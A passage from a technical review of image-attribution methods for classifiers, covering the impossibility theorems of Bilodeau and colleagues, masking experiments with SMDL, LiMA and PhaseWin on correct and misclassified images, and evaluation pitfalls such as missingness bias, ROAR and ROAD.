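Shapley values, in contrast, are hard to compute exactly but sometimes easy to approximate. Wäldchen and colleagues say this difference arises because a Shapley calculation divides a value among the regions and doesn't have to find a small set that is certain to have a high value.

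### What an additive map can and cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed map may fail to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the whole change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

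Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees the score of one feature and wants to know how the model responds when that feature changes slightly. The user has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, both for the least favourable model. The main theorem is

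specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the score offers no improvement over guessing.

A one-pixel image shows why. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black (0), completeness requires its score to be f(0.8) − f(0).

- One model outputs 0.5 for every brightness from 0.7 to 0.9, and 0 for black. The score is 0.5, although slight changes in brightness have no effect.
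- Another model's output rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over the same range, passing 0.5 at a brightness of 0.8, and is also 0.5 for black. The score is 0, although the output is highly sensitive to the pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this trick in their proof. For any local behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both by adjusting its output far from the image.

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of small changes the user asks about, as a black baseline does for any pixel that is not nearly black. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

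The theorem is about the least favourable model, so typical models might still be easier to interpret. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For 20 test images per collection, they varied each of ten sampled pixels by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual effect with the scores.

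On these images, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether brightening a pixel raises the output and at finding the pixels to which the output is sensitive. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, so the 10% change used here was evidently too large. The experiment tested single pixels, so it gives only indirect evidence about maps of larger regions.

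The theorem does not directly apply to a region that is either visible or masked, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values. But a similar ambiguity arises. Suppose two regions each add 0.3 to the probability of the true class, whether or not the other is visible. Their Shapley values are 0.3 each, and masking either one lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3. In another photograph, the probability is 0.6 when either region or both are visible. The Shapley values are again 0.3 each, but masking one region changes nothing. A user who sees only the map cannot tell whether masking one region would lower the probability.

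RISE, HSIC-Attribution, Grad-CAM, SMDL and LiMA are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. This does not show that they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that mathematical guarantees for masking methods such as RISE are still lacking.

They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most as fast as a pixel's brightness, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 within a brightness range of 0.05. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with 92% probability and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

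A subset search already contains direct tests of this kind. If LiMA finds a set of regions that gives the true class a probability of 0.80, anyone can confirm that number by running the classifier once on the masked image, whether or not F is submodular. A single run cannot confirm that the set is the smallest that does so, or that the omitted regions caused the error.

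## Masking experiments: results on correct and misclassified images

Without an approximation guarantee, the case for subset search depends on how well it works in practice. Most of the evidence comes from three studies led by the Institute of Information Engineering in Beijing. All three measure insertion and deletion, and for misclassified images they also measure the highest confidence.

| Study | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Target class for errors |
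|---|---|---|---|
| SMDL | 600 birds, 4,000 faces | 400 birds | true |
| LiMA | 5,000 ImageNet photographs per model, 600 birds, 4,000 faces, 618 sound recordings | 2,000 ImageNet photographs per model, 400 birds, 1,000 lung-tissue images, 309 sound recordings | true |
| PhaseWin | 5,000 ImageNet photographs per model | 2,000 ImageNet photographs per model | wrong, then true |

### Correctly classified images

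SMDL reorders the patches of an existing map, so Chen and colleagues compared each map with its reordered version. They tested six methods on bird images and two face datasets, Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, and SMDL improved both scores in every case. Weak maps gained the most. On Celeb-A, SMDL raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 0.372 to 0.493, but HSIC-Attribution scored 0.569 without reordering.

HSIC-Attribution gained 6.1% on birds, 1.1% on Celeb-A and only 0.2% on VGG-Face2. Even the 6.1% overstates the progress, because HSIC-Attribution was not the best existing method for birds. Grad-CAM alone scored 0.722, compared with 0.726 for the best SMDL result.

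LiMA reached 0.775 on the same kind of bird images. On faces it improved on the best earlier map by only 2 to 3%. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that face photographs involve fewer interactions between regions because the faces are all aligned the same way.

The gains on ImageNet were much larger. These are insertion scores from the LiMA paper for six models, including LanguageBind, which like CLIP matches images with text:

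| Model | HSIC-Attribution | RISE | SMDL | LiMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.440 | 0.535 | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| ImageBind | 0.441 | 0.470 | 0.665 | 0.746 |
| LanguageBind | 0.407 | 0.475 | 0.508 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.445 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.654 |
| Swin-L | 0.553 | 0.566 | 0.681 | 0.763 |
| MambaVision | 0.275 | 0.294 | 0.312 | 0.368 |

LiMA also had the best deletion score on five of these six models. The exception was ResNet-101, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.052 and LiMA 0.057.

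The advantage is less clear on μFidelity, which masks parts of the image and checks whether the drop in the model's output matches the importance the map gave to those parts. On ResNet-101, HSIC-Attribution scored 0.58 and LiMA 0.42. In the PhaseWin tests on CLIP, Gu and colleagues found that plain gradients beat greedy search on this measure, 0.188 to 0.174, although the gradients' insertion score was barely half that of greedy search. Chen and colleagues object that μFidelity may miss part of a map's quality because a network's output need not be a linear combination of its inputs. The objection is fair, but it also means that the large gains concern the order of the regions and are much weaker evidence about the importance values on the map.

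### Why the same method gets different scores

For HSIC-Attribution on CLIP (ViT-L), the LiMA paper gives an insertion score of 0.440 and the PhaseWin paper 0.676, both on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The results for ResNet-101 differ just as much:

| Method | Insertion, LiMA paper | Insertion, PhaseWin paper | Deletion, LiMA paper | Deletion, PhaseWin paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
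| Input gradients | 0.261 | 0.465 | 0.115 | 0.364 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | 0.506 | 0.052 | 0.335 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.445 | 0.613 | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| RISE | 0.492 | 0.608 | 0.110 | 0.243 |
| Subset search | 0.654 (LiMA) | 0.793 (greedy) | 0.057 | 0.145 |

One cause is that the tests reveal different units. The LiMA paper defines both scores over the most important individual inputs, so a pixel-level map reveals scattered pixels. Gu and colleagues first pool every map into about 50 superpixels and reveal each one whole. Integrated Gradients produces a speckled map, and scattered pixels on a black background give the network little to recognise, which explains the method's poor insertion score of 0.148. Removing scattered pixels also ruins a photograph quickly, which helps the deletion score. Pooling reverses both effects, and Integrated Gradients goes from the best deletion score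 in its column to one of the worst.

The number of masks also differs. Chen and colleagues gave RISE and HSIC-Attribution 500 masks each, while LiMA needed up to 1,660 runs of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks for RISE, and Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 for HSIC-Attribution. In the PhaseWin tests, RISE had 5,000 runs, HSIC-Attribution 1,536 and greedy search about 1,750, so the comparison was fairer to the baselines.

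The two papers also calculate the area under the curve differently, but with 40 to 50 regions, using bars instead of trapezoids changes a score by only about 0.01. Pooling cannot explain the last row of the table either, because LiMA and greedy search both work with whole superpixels. The papers used different samples of photographs and different value functions for the search, and neither tested how much each of these choices matters.

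The better-equipped baselines reduced the lead of subset search on CLIP, but not on ResNet-101. LiMA led the better of RISE and HSIC-Attribution by 0.21 on CLIP and 0.16 on ResNet-101. In the PhaseWin tests, greedy search led by 0.15 on CLIP and 0.18 on ResNet-101. Some advantage was expected because greedy search in PhaseWin maximises the same probability that the insertion score measures.

### Misclassified images, explained for the true class

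For the 400 misclassified birds, SMDL with HSIC-Attribution as the prior map raised the average highest confidence in the true species from 0.249 to 0.451, a gain of 81%. Within the first quarter of the image, it rose from 0.171 to 0.243. The insertion score rose from 0.145 to 0.177, or 22.5%. (The abstract gives this as 18.4%, which is the increase divided by the new score instead of the old one.)

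Every order ends with the whole photograph, so a method can get part of its highest confidence from that last step without finding anything. On these birds, for example, Kernel SHAP's average highest confidence was 0.264 over the whole range but only 0.057 with up to three quarters of the image revealed, so it found almost nothing before the photograph was nearly complete. The average probability of the true species on the whole photograph cannot have been more than 0.249, or HSIC-Attribution would have scored higher.

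On three other networks, the gain in highest confidence over HSIC-Attribution was 70% (VGG-19), 84% (MobileNetV2) and 23% (EfficientNetV2-M). The gain in insertion was smaller, between 5% and 18%.

For these errors, Chen and colleagues compared SMDL with HSIC-Attribution and two relatives of Grad-CAM, but not with RISE. The LiMA paper added RISE, and the picture changed. Each cell gives the average highest confidence in the true class, then the insertion score:

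| Model and images | RISE | SMDL | LiMA, superpixels | LiMA, Segment Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L), ImageNet | 0.488 / 0.183 | 0.399 / 0.202 | 0.758 / 0.479 | 0.788 / 0.415 |
| ImageBind, ImageNet | 0.516 / 0.224 | 0.635 / 0.393 | 0.756 / 0.468 | 0.787 / 0.424 |
| LanguageBind, ImageNet | 0.292 / 0.150 | 0.351 / 0.181 | 0.598 / 0.348 | 0.696 / 0.348 |
| ResNet-101, birds | 0.381 / 0.224 | 0.451 / 0.177 | 0.600 / 0.369 | 0.792 / 0.403 |
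| MobileNetV2, birds | 0.428 / 0.257 | 0.537 / 0.192 | 0.628 / 0.345 | 0.735 / 0.330 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, birds | 0.370 / 0.227 | 0.331 / 0.175 | 0.486 / 0.352 | 0.600 / 0.386 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 0.517 / 0.147 | – | 0.692 / 0.340 | – |

On misclassified birds, RISE had a better insertion score than SMDL on all three networks, and on EfficientNetV2-M it also had a higher peak confidence. On ResNet-101, SMDL's peak confidence was 81% higher than HSIC-Attribution's but only 19% higher than RISE's. SMDL's success therefore depended partly on which methods it was compared with.

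LiMA beat RISE in every row. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement in highest confidence of 86.1% over the best competing methods across their tests. The improvement is also larger on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. With CLIP, LiMA's insertion score was 2.6 times that of RISE on misclassified photographs and 1.4 times on correctly classified ones. This fits the finding that sudden drops in the target response are more frequent on misclassified images, since a method like RISE, which averages over random masks, tends to miss such interactions.

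Segment Anything produced higher peaks than superpixels on all six models where LiMA used both. Its insertion score was lower or equal on the three ImageNet models and one bird network, MobileNetV2, but higher on the other two bird networks.

The LiMA paper reports average probabilities and does not count how many predictions the search corrected. The averages do set a lower limit, however. Suppose a share p of the images reaches a true-class probability above one half, where no other class can win. These images contribute at most 1 each to the average and the others at most 0.5 each, so

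average ≤ p + (1 − p)/2, and therefore p ≥ 2 × average − 1

LiMA's average of 0.758 on CLIP's errors means that it must have found a set of regions that corrects the prediction for at least 52% of them. For ResNet-101 on birds, the minimum is 20% with superpixels and 58% with Segment Anything. For SMDL, it is 27% with ImageBind and 7% with MobileNetV2. SMDL's other averages and most of the RISE averages are below one half, so they give no minimum, although both methods may well have corrected many predictions there too.

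The lung-tissue result needs more caution because QuiltNet, a model for medical images, classified the images into only three classes. RISE reached an average peak of 0.499 within the first quarter of the image and 0.517 over the whole range, but its insertion score was only 0.147. The true class's probability therefore tended to peak while most of the image was still black, and then fall. With so few classes, the model may assign the true class a fairly high probability on an almost empty image, whether or not the visible part contains relevant tissue.

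On sound recordings, LiMA used a 10 by 10 grid of patches and reached an average highest confidence of 0.503 with ImageBind and 0.577 with LanguageBind. Integrated Gradients, the best of the other methods, reached 0.390 and 0.425. With ImageBind, Integrated Gradients had reached only 0.078 by the time three quarters of the recording was visible, so its peak came later. The complete recording cannot have given the true class more than 0.166 on average, the peak for HSIC-Attribution, so leaving out a small part of the recording apparently accounted for most of Integrated Gradients' peak confidence.

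### The same errors, explained for the wrong class and the true class

Gu and colleagues explained each misclassified photograph twice, which makes it possible to compare the two targets directly. They tested CLIP with a vision transformer (ViT-L/14), CLIP with a convolutional network (RN101) and an ordinary ResNet-101. The insertion scores were:

| Model | Photographs and target | HSIC-Attribution | RISE | PhaseWin | Greedy search |
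|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | correct | 0.676 | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| | misclassified, wrong class | 0.404 | 0.413 | 0.642 | 0.684 |
| | misclassified, true class | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| CLIP RN101 | correct | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| | misclassified, wrong class | 0.237 | 0.254 | 0.426 | 0.483 |
| | misclassified, true class | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.219 | 0.275 |
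| ResNet-101 | correct | 0.613 | 0.608 | 0.767 | 0.793 |
| | misclassified, wrong class | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.631 | 0.667 |
| | misclassified, true class | 0.110 | 0.146 | 0.387 | 0.436 |

All the methods score lower on the true class, which starts with a weaker response. On ResNet-101, greedy search had an insertion score 0.29 higher than that of RISE for both the wrong class and the true class. The ratio between their scores grows as the target gets weaker, from 1.3 on correct photographs to 1.8 for the wrong class and 3.0 for the true class. The ratio is higher for the true class than for the wrong class only because RISE scores so low on the true class. Subset search therefore helps with errors in general, rather than especially with the true class.

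In the misclassified photographs, greedy search found regions that raised ResNet-101's probability for the wrong class to a peak of 0.867 on average, and other regions that raised its probability for the true class to 0.661. By the argument used for the birds, the average probabilities for the whole photographs were at most 0.573 for the wrong class and 0.247 for the true class, so the search raised them by at least 0.29 and 0.41 respectively. At least 32% of the misclassified photographs contained a set of regions that would have corrected the prediction.

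A typical misclassified photograph thus contains enough evidence for the network to classify it fairly confidently as either the predicted class or the correct one. However, Gu and colleagues did not run the search with a third class as the target, neither predicted nor correct, which would have shown how high a search can push the probability of an arbitrary label.

The deletion score is meaningful for the wrong class, because that class starts with a high probability. On ResNet-101, greedy search scored 0.056 and RISE scored 0.107, so masking the regions that greedy search ranked highest lowered the wrong class's probability much faster. Greedy search also had the better deletion score for the true class (0.018 against 0.032), but scores this low are hard to interpret.

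The true-class results on CLIP are close to those in the LiMA paper, despite the differences in method. Greedy search scored 0.483 here, compared with 0.479 for LiMA in that paper. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the results came from two different groups. Increasing the number of masks from 500 to 5,000 and pooling the map into superpixels raised RISE's score only from 0.183 to 0.199, so a shortage of masks explains little of the gap on misclassified images.

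### Do errors rest on larger parts of the image?

If a network makes mistakes when the evidence is scattered, its wrong labels should require more of the image than its correct ones. The pixel sets that Kelly and colleagues computed were slightly larger for wrong predictions. They also found statistically significant differences between architectures in the size and position of the sets, with two recent designs, ConvNext and EVA, especially far from the rest. A set that is unusually large for one network may therefore be normal for another.

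*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, Sufficient Input Subsets were larger on average for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, with the difference given as a percentage of the misclassified average. Different definitions may explain the disagreement. Kelly and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, which can happen even at very low confidence, whereas a Sufficient Input Subset has to reach a fixed confidence. The dataset may also contribute, since CIFAR-10 has tiny images and only ten classes.

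A network may not have found the object even when a small set of pixels is sufficient for its prediction. In the same study, people who saw only 5% of the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole images. Networks classified the same sparse images with very high accuracy. People did better when an image kept more pixels, so the paper treats larger sufficient sets as a sign that a network uses evidence that people can also recognise.

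Both studies measure the evidence for the label that the network chose. The masking experiments give only a rough estimate of how much of the image the evidence for the true class occupies, but they suggest that this evidence is often compact. On CLIP's errors, LiMA reached an average true-class probability of 0.568 using no more than a quarter of the image, which is three quarters of its peak of 0.758. In the PhaseWin tests on ResNet-101, greedy search reached 97% of its peak within half the image for both the wrong class and the true class. The true class therefore did not need more of the image than the wrong class, at least at this coarse resolution.

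### Running times

Chen and colleagues timed their methods on one NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. The table gives the average number of seconds per image:

| Model | Integrated Gradients | RISE, 500 masks | Kernel SHAP, 1,000 samples | LiMA, 49 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| ImageBind | 5.1 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 |
| LanguageBind | 29.1 | 67.5 | 138.6 | 199.4 |

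At these speeds, explaining 2,000 LanguageBind errors takes more than four and a half days. LiMA was slower than RISE mainly because RISE used so few masks. With the 5,000 masks used in the PhaseWin tests, RISE would take about 20 seconds per image on CLIP, more than twice as long as LiMA.

In the LiMA paper's ablation on ImageBind with 49 regions, searching from both ends took 20 seconds, compared with 32 for ordinary greedy search. The main table lists about twice the 20 seconds, so the relative saving is probably more dependable than either of those times.

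Dividing images into 100 regions instead of 49 raised the time on ImageBind from 20 to 158 seconds, although the number of evaluations rises less than fourfold. The finer division helped mainly on misclassified images, where it raised the average highest confidence from 0.756 to 0.810. Chen and colleagues recommend LiMA for work that can wait, such as audits and research, and warn that it may not suit tasks that are urgent or have strict limits on response time, or commercial models that charge for each run.

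PhaseWin roughly halves the cost of greedy search. Over the nine combinations of model and target in the table above, it needed 955 runs of the model on average, compared with 1,745. (Greedy search on 50 regions would take 2,550, which suggests that the photographs had about 41 regions on average. Superpixel programs often return fewer regions than requested.)

The PhaseWin shortcut loses the most quality when the target class is weakest. It kept 95% of greedy search's insertion score on correctly classified photographs. On misclassified photographs, it kept 93% when explaining the wrong class and 87% when explaining the true class. The full search is therefore most worthwhile for finding evidence the network failed to use.

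The reduction in runs is larger for object detectors, but the largest reductions come from comparisons that used different numbers of regions. For objects in the COCO collection that the detector Grounding DINO found but labelled wrongly, PhaseWin with 50 regions needed 477 runs and had an insertion score of 0.261, while greedy search with 100 regions needed 10,100 runs and scored 0.336. RISE scored 0.217 with 5,000 runs. With 100 regions, PhaseWin needed 2,595 runs, about a quarter as many as greedy search, and scored 0.302. For objects that the detector missed completely, PhaseWin scored slightly higher than greedy search, 0.216 to 0.210.

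### Where PhaseWin departs from greedy search

The loss varies widely between images. Gu and colleagues compared the two searches on 27,000 pairs of results from all three classifiers, including both correctly classified and misclassified photographs. On a scale from 0 to 100, greedy search scored 4.1 points higher on average. It led by more than ten points in 13.1% of the pairs, and these pairs accounted for 54% of its total advantage. The share of pairs with such a lead was 7.7% for ResNet-101, 11.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 20.1% for CLIP RN101.

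Without these pairs, the remaining gap is less than 2%. This figure sounds better than it is, because Gu and colleagues excluded the pairs with the largest gaps, which would improve any method's average. A user also can't tell which images belong to the 13.1% without running the full search.

Gu and colleagues attribute the large gaps to the way the superpixel program divides the image, not to PhaseWin. When the program splits the decisive evidence into small, unstable fragments, a region's first score poorly predicts its later value, and PhaseWin may postpone the fragment that matters. In the three examples with the largest gaps, dividing the photograph into fewer regions let PhaseWin match greedy search.

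This is only partly convincing. Greedy search found the evidence among the same fragments, so PhaseWin's reliance on early scores must be part of the cause. Using fewer regions may also hurt results on misclassified images, where finer regions helped LiMA find higher peaks. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often the remedy works.

### Tests by other groups

Gupta and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, independently tested subset methods on several pairs of image collections, with one collection in each pair similar to the training images and the other different. They found that the methods became less reliable on unfamiliar images and that the explanations became sensitive to the model's uncertainty.

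Their result is relevant to wrong predictions because classifiers tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. The misclassified photographs in the three Beijing studies come from the same standard collections as the correctly classified ones, so they are fairly ordinary images. The large gains on them may not carry over to images from a camera, hospital or habitat not represented in the classifier's training data.

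## Whether partly masked images are a fair test

The insertion, deletion and highest-confidence figures for SMDL, LiMA and PhaseWin were all measured on photographs with large parts hidden. They may be unreliable because the search could simply maximise what the test measures, the hidden areas could change the output by themselves, and a set of regions could give high confidence without containing anything a person would recognise. Testing this last possibility for wrong predictions would require a control experiment that apparently nobody has published.

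### Searching for what the test measures

LiMA's search maximises nearly the same quantity that the insertion and deletion scores measure. The difference is that the search uses a cosine and the tests use a probability. In PhaseWin, both use the probability. This gives LiMA and PhaseWin an advantage over RISE and HSIC-Attribution, which do not search for the order that scores best on the test.

Whether partly masked images are a fair test depends on the claim. Searching directly is the right way to find which few regions, shown on black, give a class a high probability, and the insertion score is a valid check on the result. The objection applies when the score is also taken as evidence that the classifier relied on those regions in the whole photograph.

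A search can also benefit from luck. Suppose the exact outline of the black area shifts the output at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05, for reasons unrelated to the content. For a map with a fixed order, these shifts average out to zero. A search that tries 49 equally good regions and keeps the best one gains about 2.2 standard deviations, or 0.11. When only ten regions are left to try, it still gains 0.08. These lucky shifts count as success because the test uses the same masked images as the search.

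Testing with a different fill would remove much of this advantage. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) did this for masks found by optimisation, simplifying them and applying them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with three fills: a constant colour, noise and blur. All three quickly lowered the class probability, so the masks did not depend on one fill. LiMA's search and its tests both use a black fill.

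LiMA can also be tested on a measure that its search does not maximise, such as μFidelity. On CLIP (ViT-L), LiMA beat RISE by 39% on insertion but by only 3% on μFidelity. On the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, Chen and colleagues found that HSIC-Attribution beat LiMA on μFidelity, 0.437 to 0.383.

### What black areas do to a classifier

A classifier doesn't ignore the blacked-out part of a photograph. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50. With half of the image black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to classify the pattern of black squares. Even with a quarter of the image black, most of its predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, and the label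 often changed even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

The bias can make a test of maps useless. Jain and colleagues masked the top-ranked regions of photographs using four rankings: ResNet-50's own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, the map of a vision transformer, and a random order. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real map from a random order. The maps were also unstable. When LIME used different fill colours, the top regions overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen ones.

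Vision transformers can avoid the problem of masked pixels because they can run with some patches missing. A small transformer tested this way kept most of its predictions with large parts of the image gone, and its own LIME map clearly beat the other three rankings. LiMA's tests set hidden pixels to zero on transformers too. Superpixels rarely follow the patch borders, but LiMA can also divide an image into square patches, which would allow patches to be left out instead.

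Missingness bias distorts the deletion score most, because the target probability tends to fall whatever the mask covers. The highest confidence is more reliable when there are many classes. If black areas push a thousand-class network towards "maze", they lower the probability of the true class for almost every image, so a search that still reaches 0.80 for that class has done so despite the bias.

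When a classifier has few classes, the bias can make an attribution method look better than it is. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were masked, although the tumour was still visible. If the same classifier mislabelled a healthy scan as "tumour", masking almost any part of it would push the prediction towards "healthy", so almost any map would appear to have found the cause of the error. LiMA's lung-tissue test could have this problem because it has only three classes. A comparison with random masks of the same size would show how much of the apparent correction comes from masking alone.

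### Retraining on masked images

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) trains networks on masked images before testing them on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) computed a map for every training and test image in ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101. They replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour and trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A better map should make these networks lose more accuracy.

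A random choice of pixels shows why retraining matters:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete photographs | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random, retrained | 63.53% |

Accuracy on the masked images falls by 76 points without retraining, but by only 13 with it. Most of the fall therefore comes from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

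Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) all did worse than the random order on all three collections. The same maps had seemed to work when the classifier was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than the random order.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest, which resembles the insertion score. After retraining, all the methods scored within a narrow range. Large differences in ordinary insertion scores may therefore partly reflect how a network responds to unfamiliar images. The experiment did not include subset search, so LiMA or PhaseWin might keep its lead after retraining.

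Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR has limits. The network it tests is not the one that produced the maps. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For wrong predictions, the change of network is the more serious limit, because a retrained network may classify the photograph correctly, leaving no error to explain. ROAR also measures accuracy over a whole collection of images, so it cannot test the explanation of a single error.

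Computing the maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would also be slow. LiMA takes about five seconds per image on ResNet-101, so this step alone would take about 74 days on one graphics card.

### Filling the gaps so that the mask doesn't show

Retraining introduces a new problem, because the shape of the mask can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes pixels on that side. A retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the gap, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

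They express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information that the mask adds to what the filled image already provides. If the mask is plainly visible in that image, this term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the shape.

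Masks alone can leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network using only the masks for CIFAR-10 images, and it named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the mask hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. Rong and colleagues then checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. In the table, 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

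| Versions compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first or least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important pixels first or least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained or not, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained or not, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the masked pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of attribution methods depended almost entirely on how the test was run. With ROAD's filling, retraining the network made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Because ROAD leaves the original network unchanged, it could in principle also test attribution maps for that network's wrong predictions.

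ROAD is now a common alternative. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between groups of pixels, uses it instead of insertion and deletion because they introduce artefacts, and instead of ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues evaluate LiMA mainly by insertion, deletion, highest confidence and μFidelity, none of which involves retraining or filling.

ROAD would probably work less well for subset search than for pixel maps. It fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, which works well when only a few are missing, but it turns a missing superpixel of a thousand pixels into a smooth blur that a network can recognise. At the start of an insertion test, when only one region is visible, ROAD would spread that region's colours over the whole image.

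A high ROAR score can also be misleading. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the scores. They attribute the improvement to a bias in ROAR towards blurry masks, which they found on CIFAR-10, street-number photographs and bird images. They also found the bias in ROAD. Maps made of solid superpixels might get better scores for the same reason.

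### Other repairs

A generative model can fill the masked parts of an image with plausible content. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) uses one to search for the smallest region that preserves the class score when the generative model fills in the rest. The images look more natural, but the result depends on a second network. In a misclassified photo of a bird, that network might replace a distracting branch with another branch, and the explanation would miss the branch.

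*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the effect of losing content from the effects of the mask's fill colour and outline shape. To isolate the effect of shape, it compares an ordinary mask with a broken-up one of the same area. Its method, layer masking, keeps the hidden region out of the network's calculations, so it needs no fill colour.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing the image or the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the class scores z of a masked image with Wz + b. It learns the matrix W and vector b from pairs of complete and masked images, so that the corrected prediction on the masked image matches the prediction on the complete one. They measure the bias by how far masking changes the overall frequency of each predicted class. In tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced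 this bias more than retraining did, and on brain scans it improved the maps from LIME and SHAP.

MCal has only 12 parameters to learn for three classes, but about a million for a thousand, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can then overfit. It also treats the prediction on the complete image as correct, even when it is wrong, which is a problem for explaining errors. If masking a distractor corrects the prediction from "hooded oriole" to "orchard oriole", MCal is trained to undo the change. One such image has little effect on what MCal learns, but if a classifier often confuses the two species in the same way, MCal may learn to suppress the changes that explain the errors.

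### Confidence without recognisable content

Classifiers can be confident about patterns that mean nothing to people, which *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* calls overinterpretation. Even a perfectly neutral mask would not solve this problem. On CIFAR-10, the paper's networks needed on average less than 5% of an image's pixels to be at least 99% confident in their predictions. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network reached 90% confidence with about 9% of the pixels, many of them outside the object. These pixels were mostly on the plate and the table for a pizza, and included patches of sky for traffic lights and street signs.

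The experiments also tested whether these sparse patterns are real regularities or accidents of one network. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Pixels shown | Trained on full images | Trained on the same kind of sparse image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | – |
| 5%, selected by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5%, selected at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

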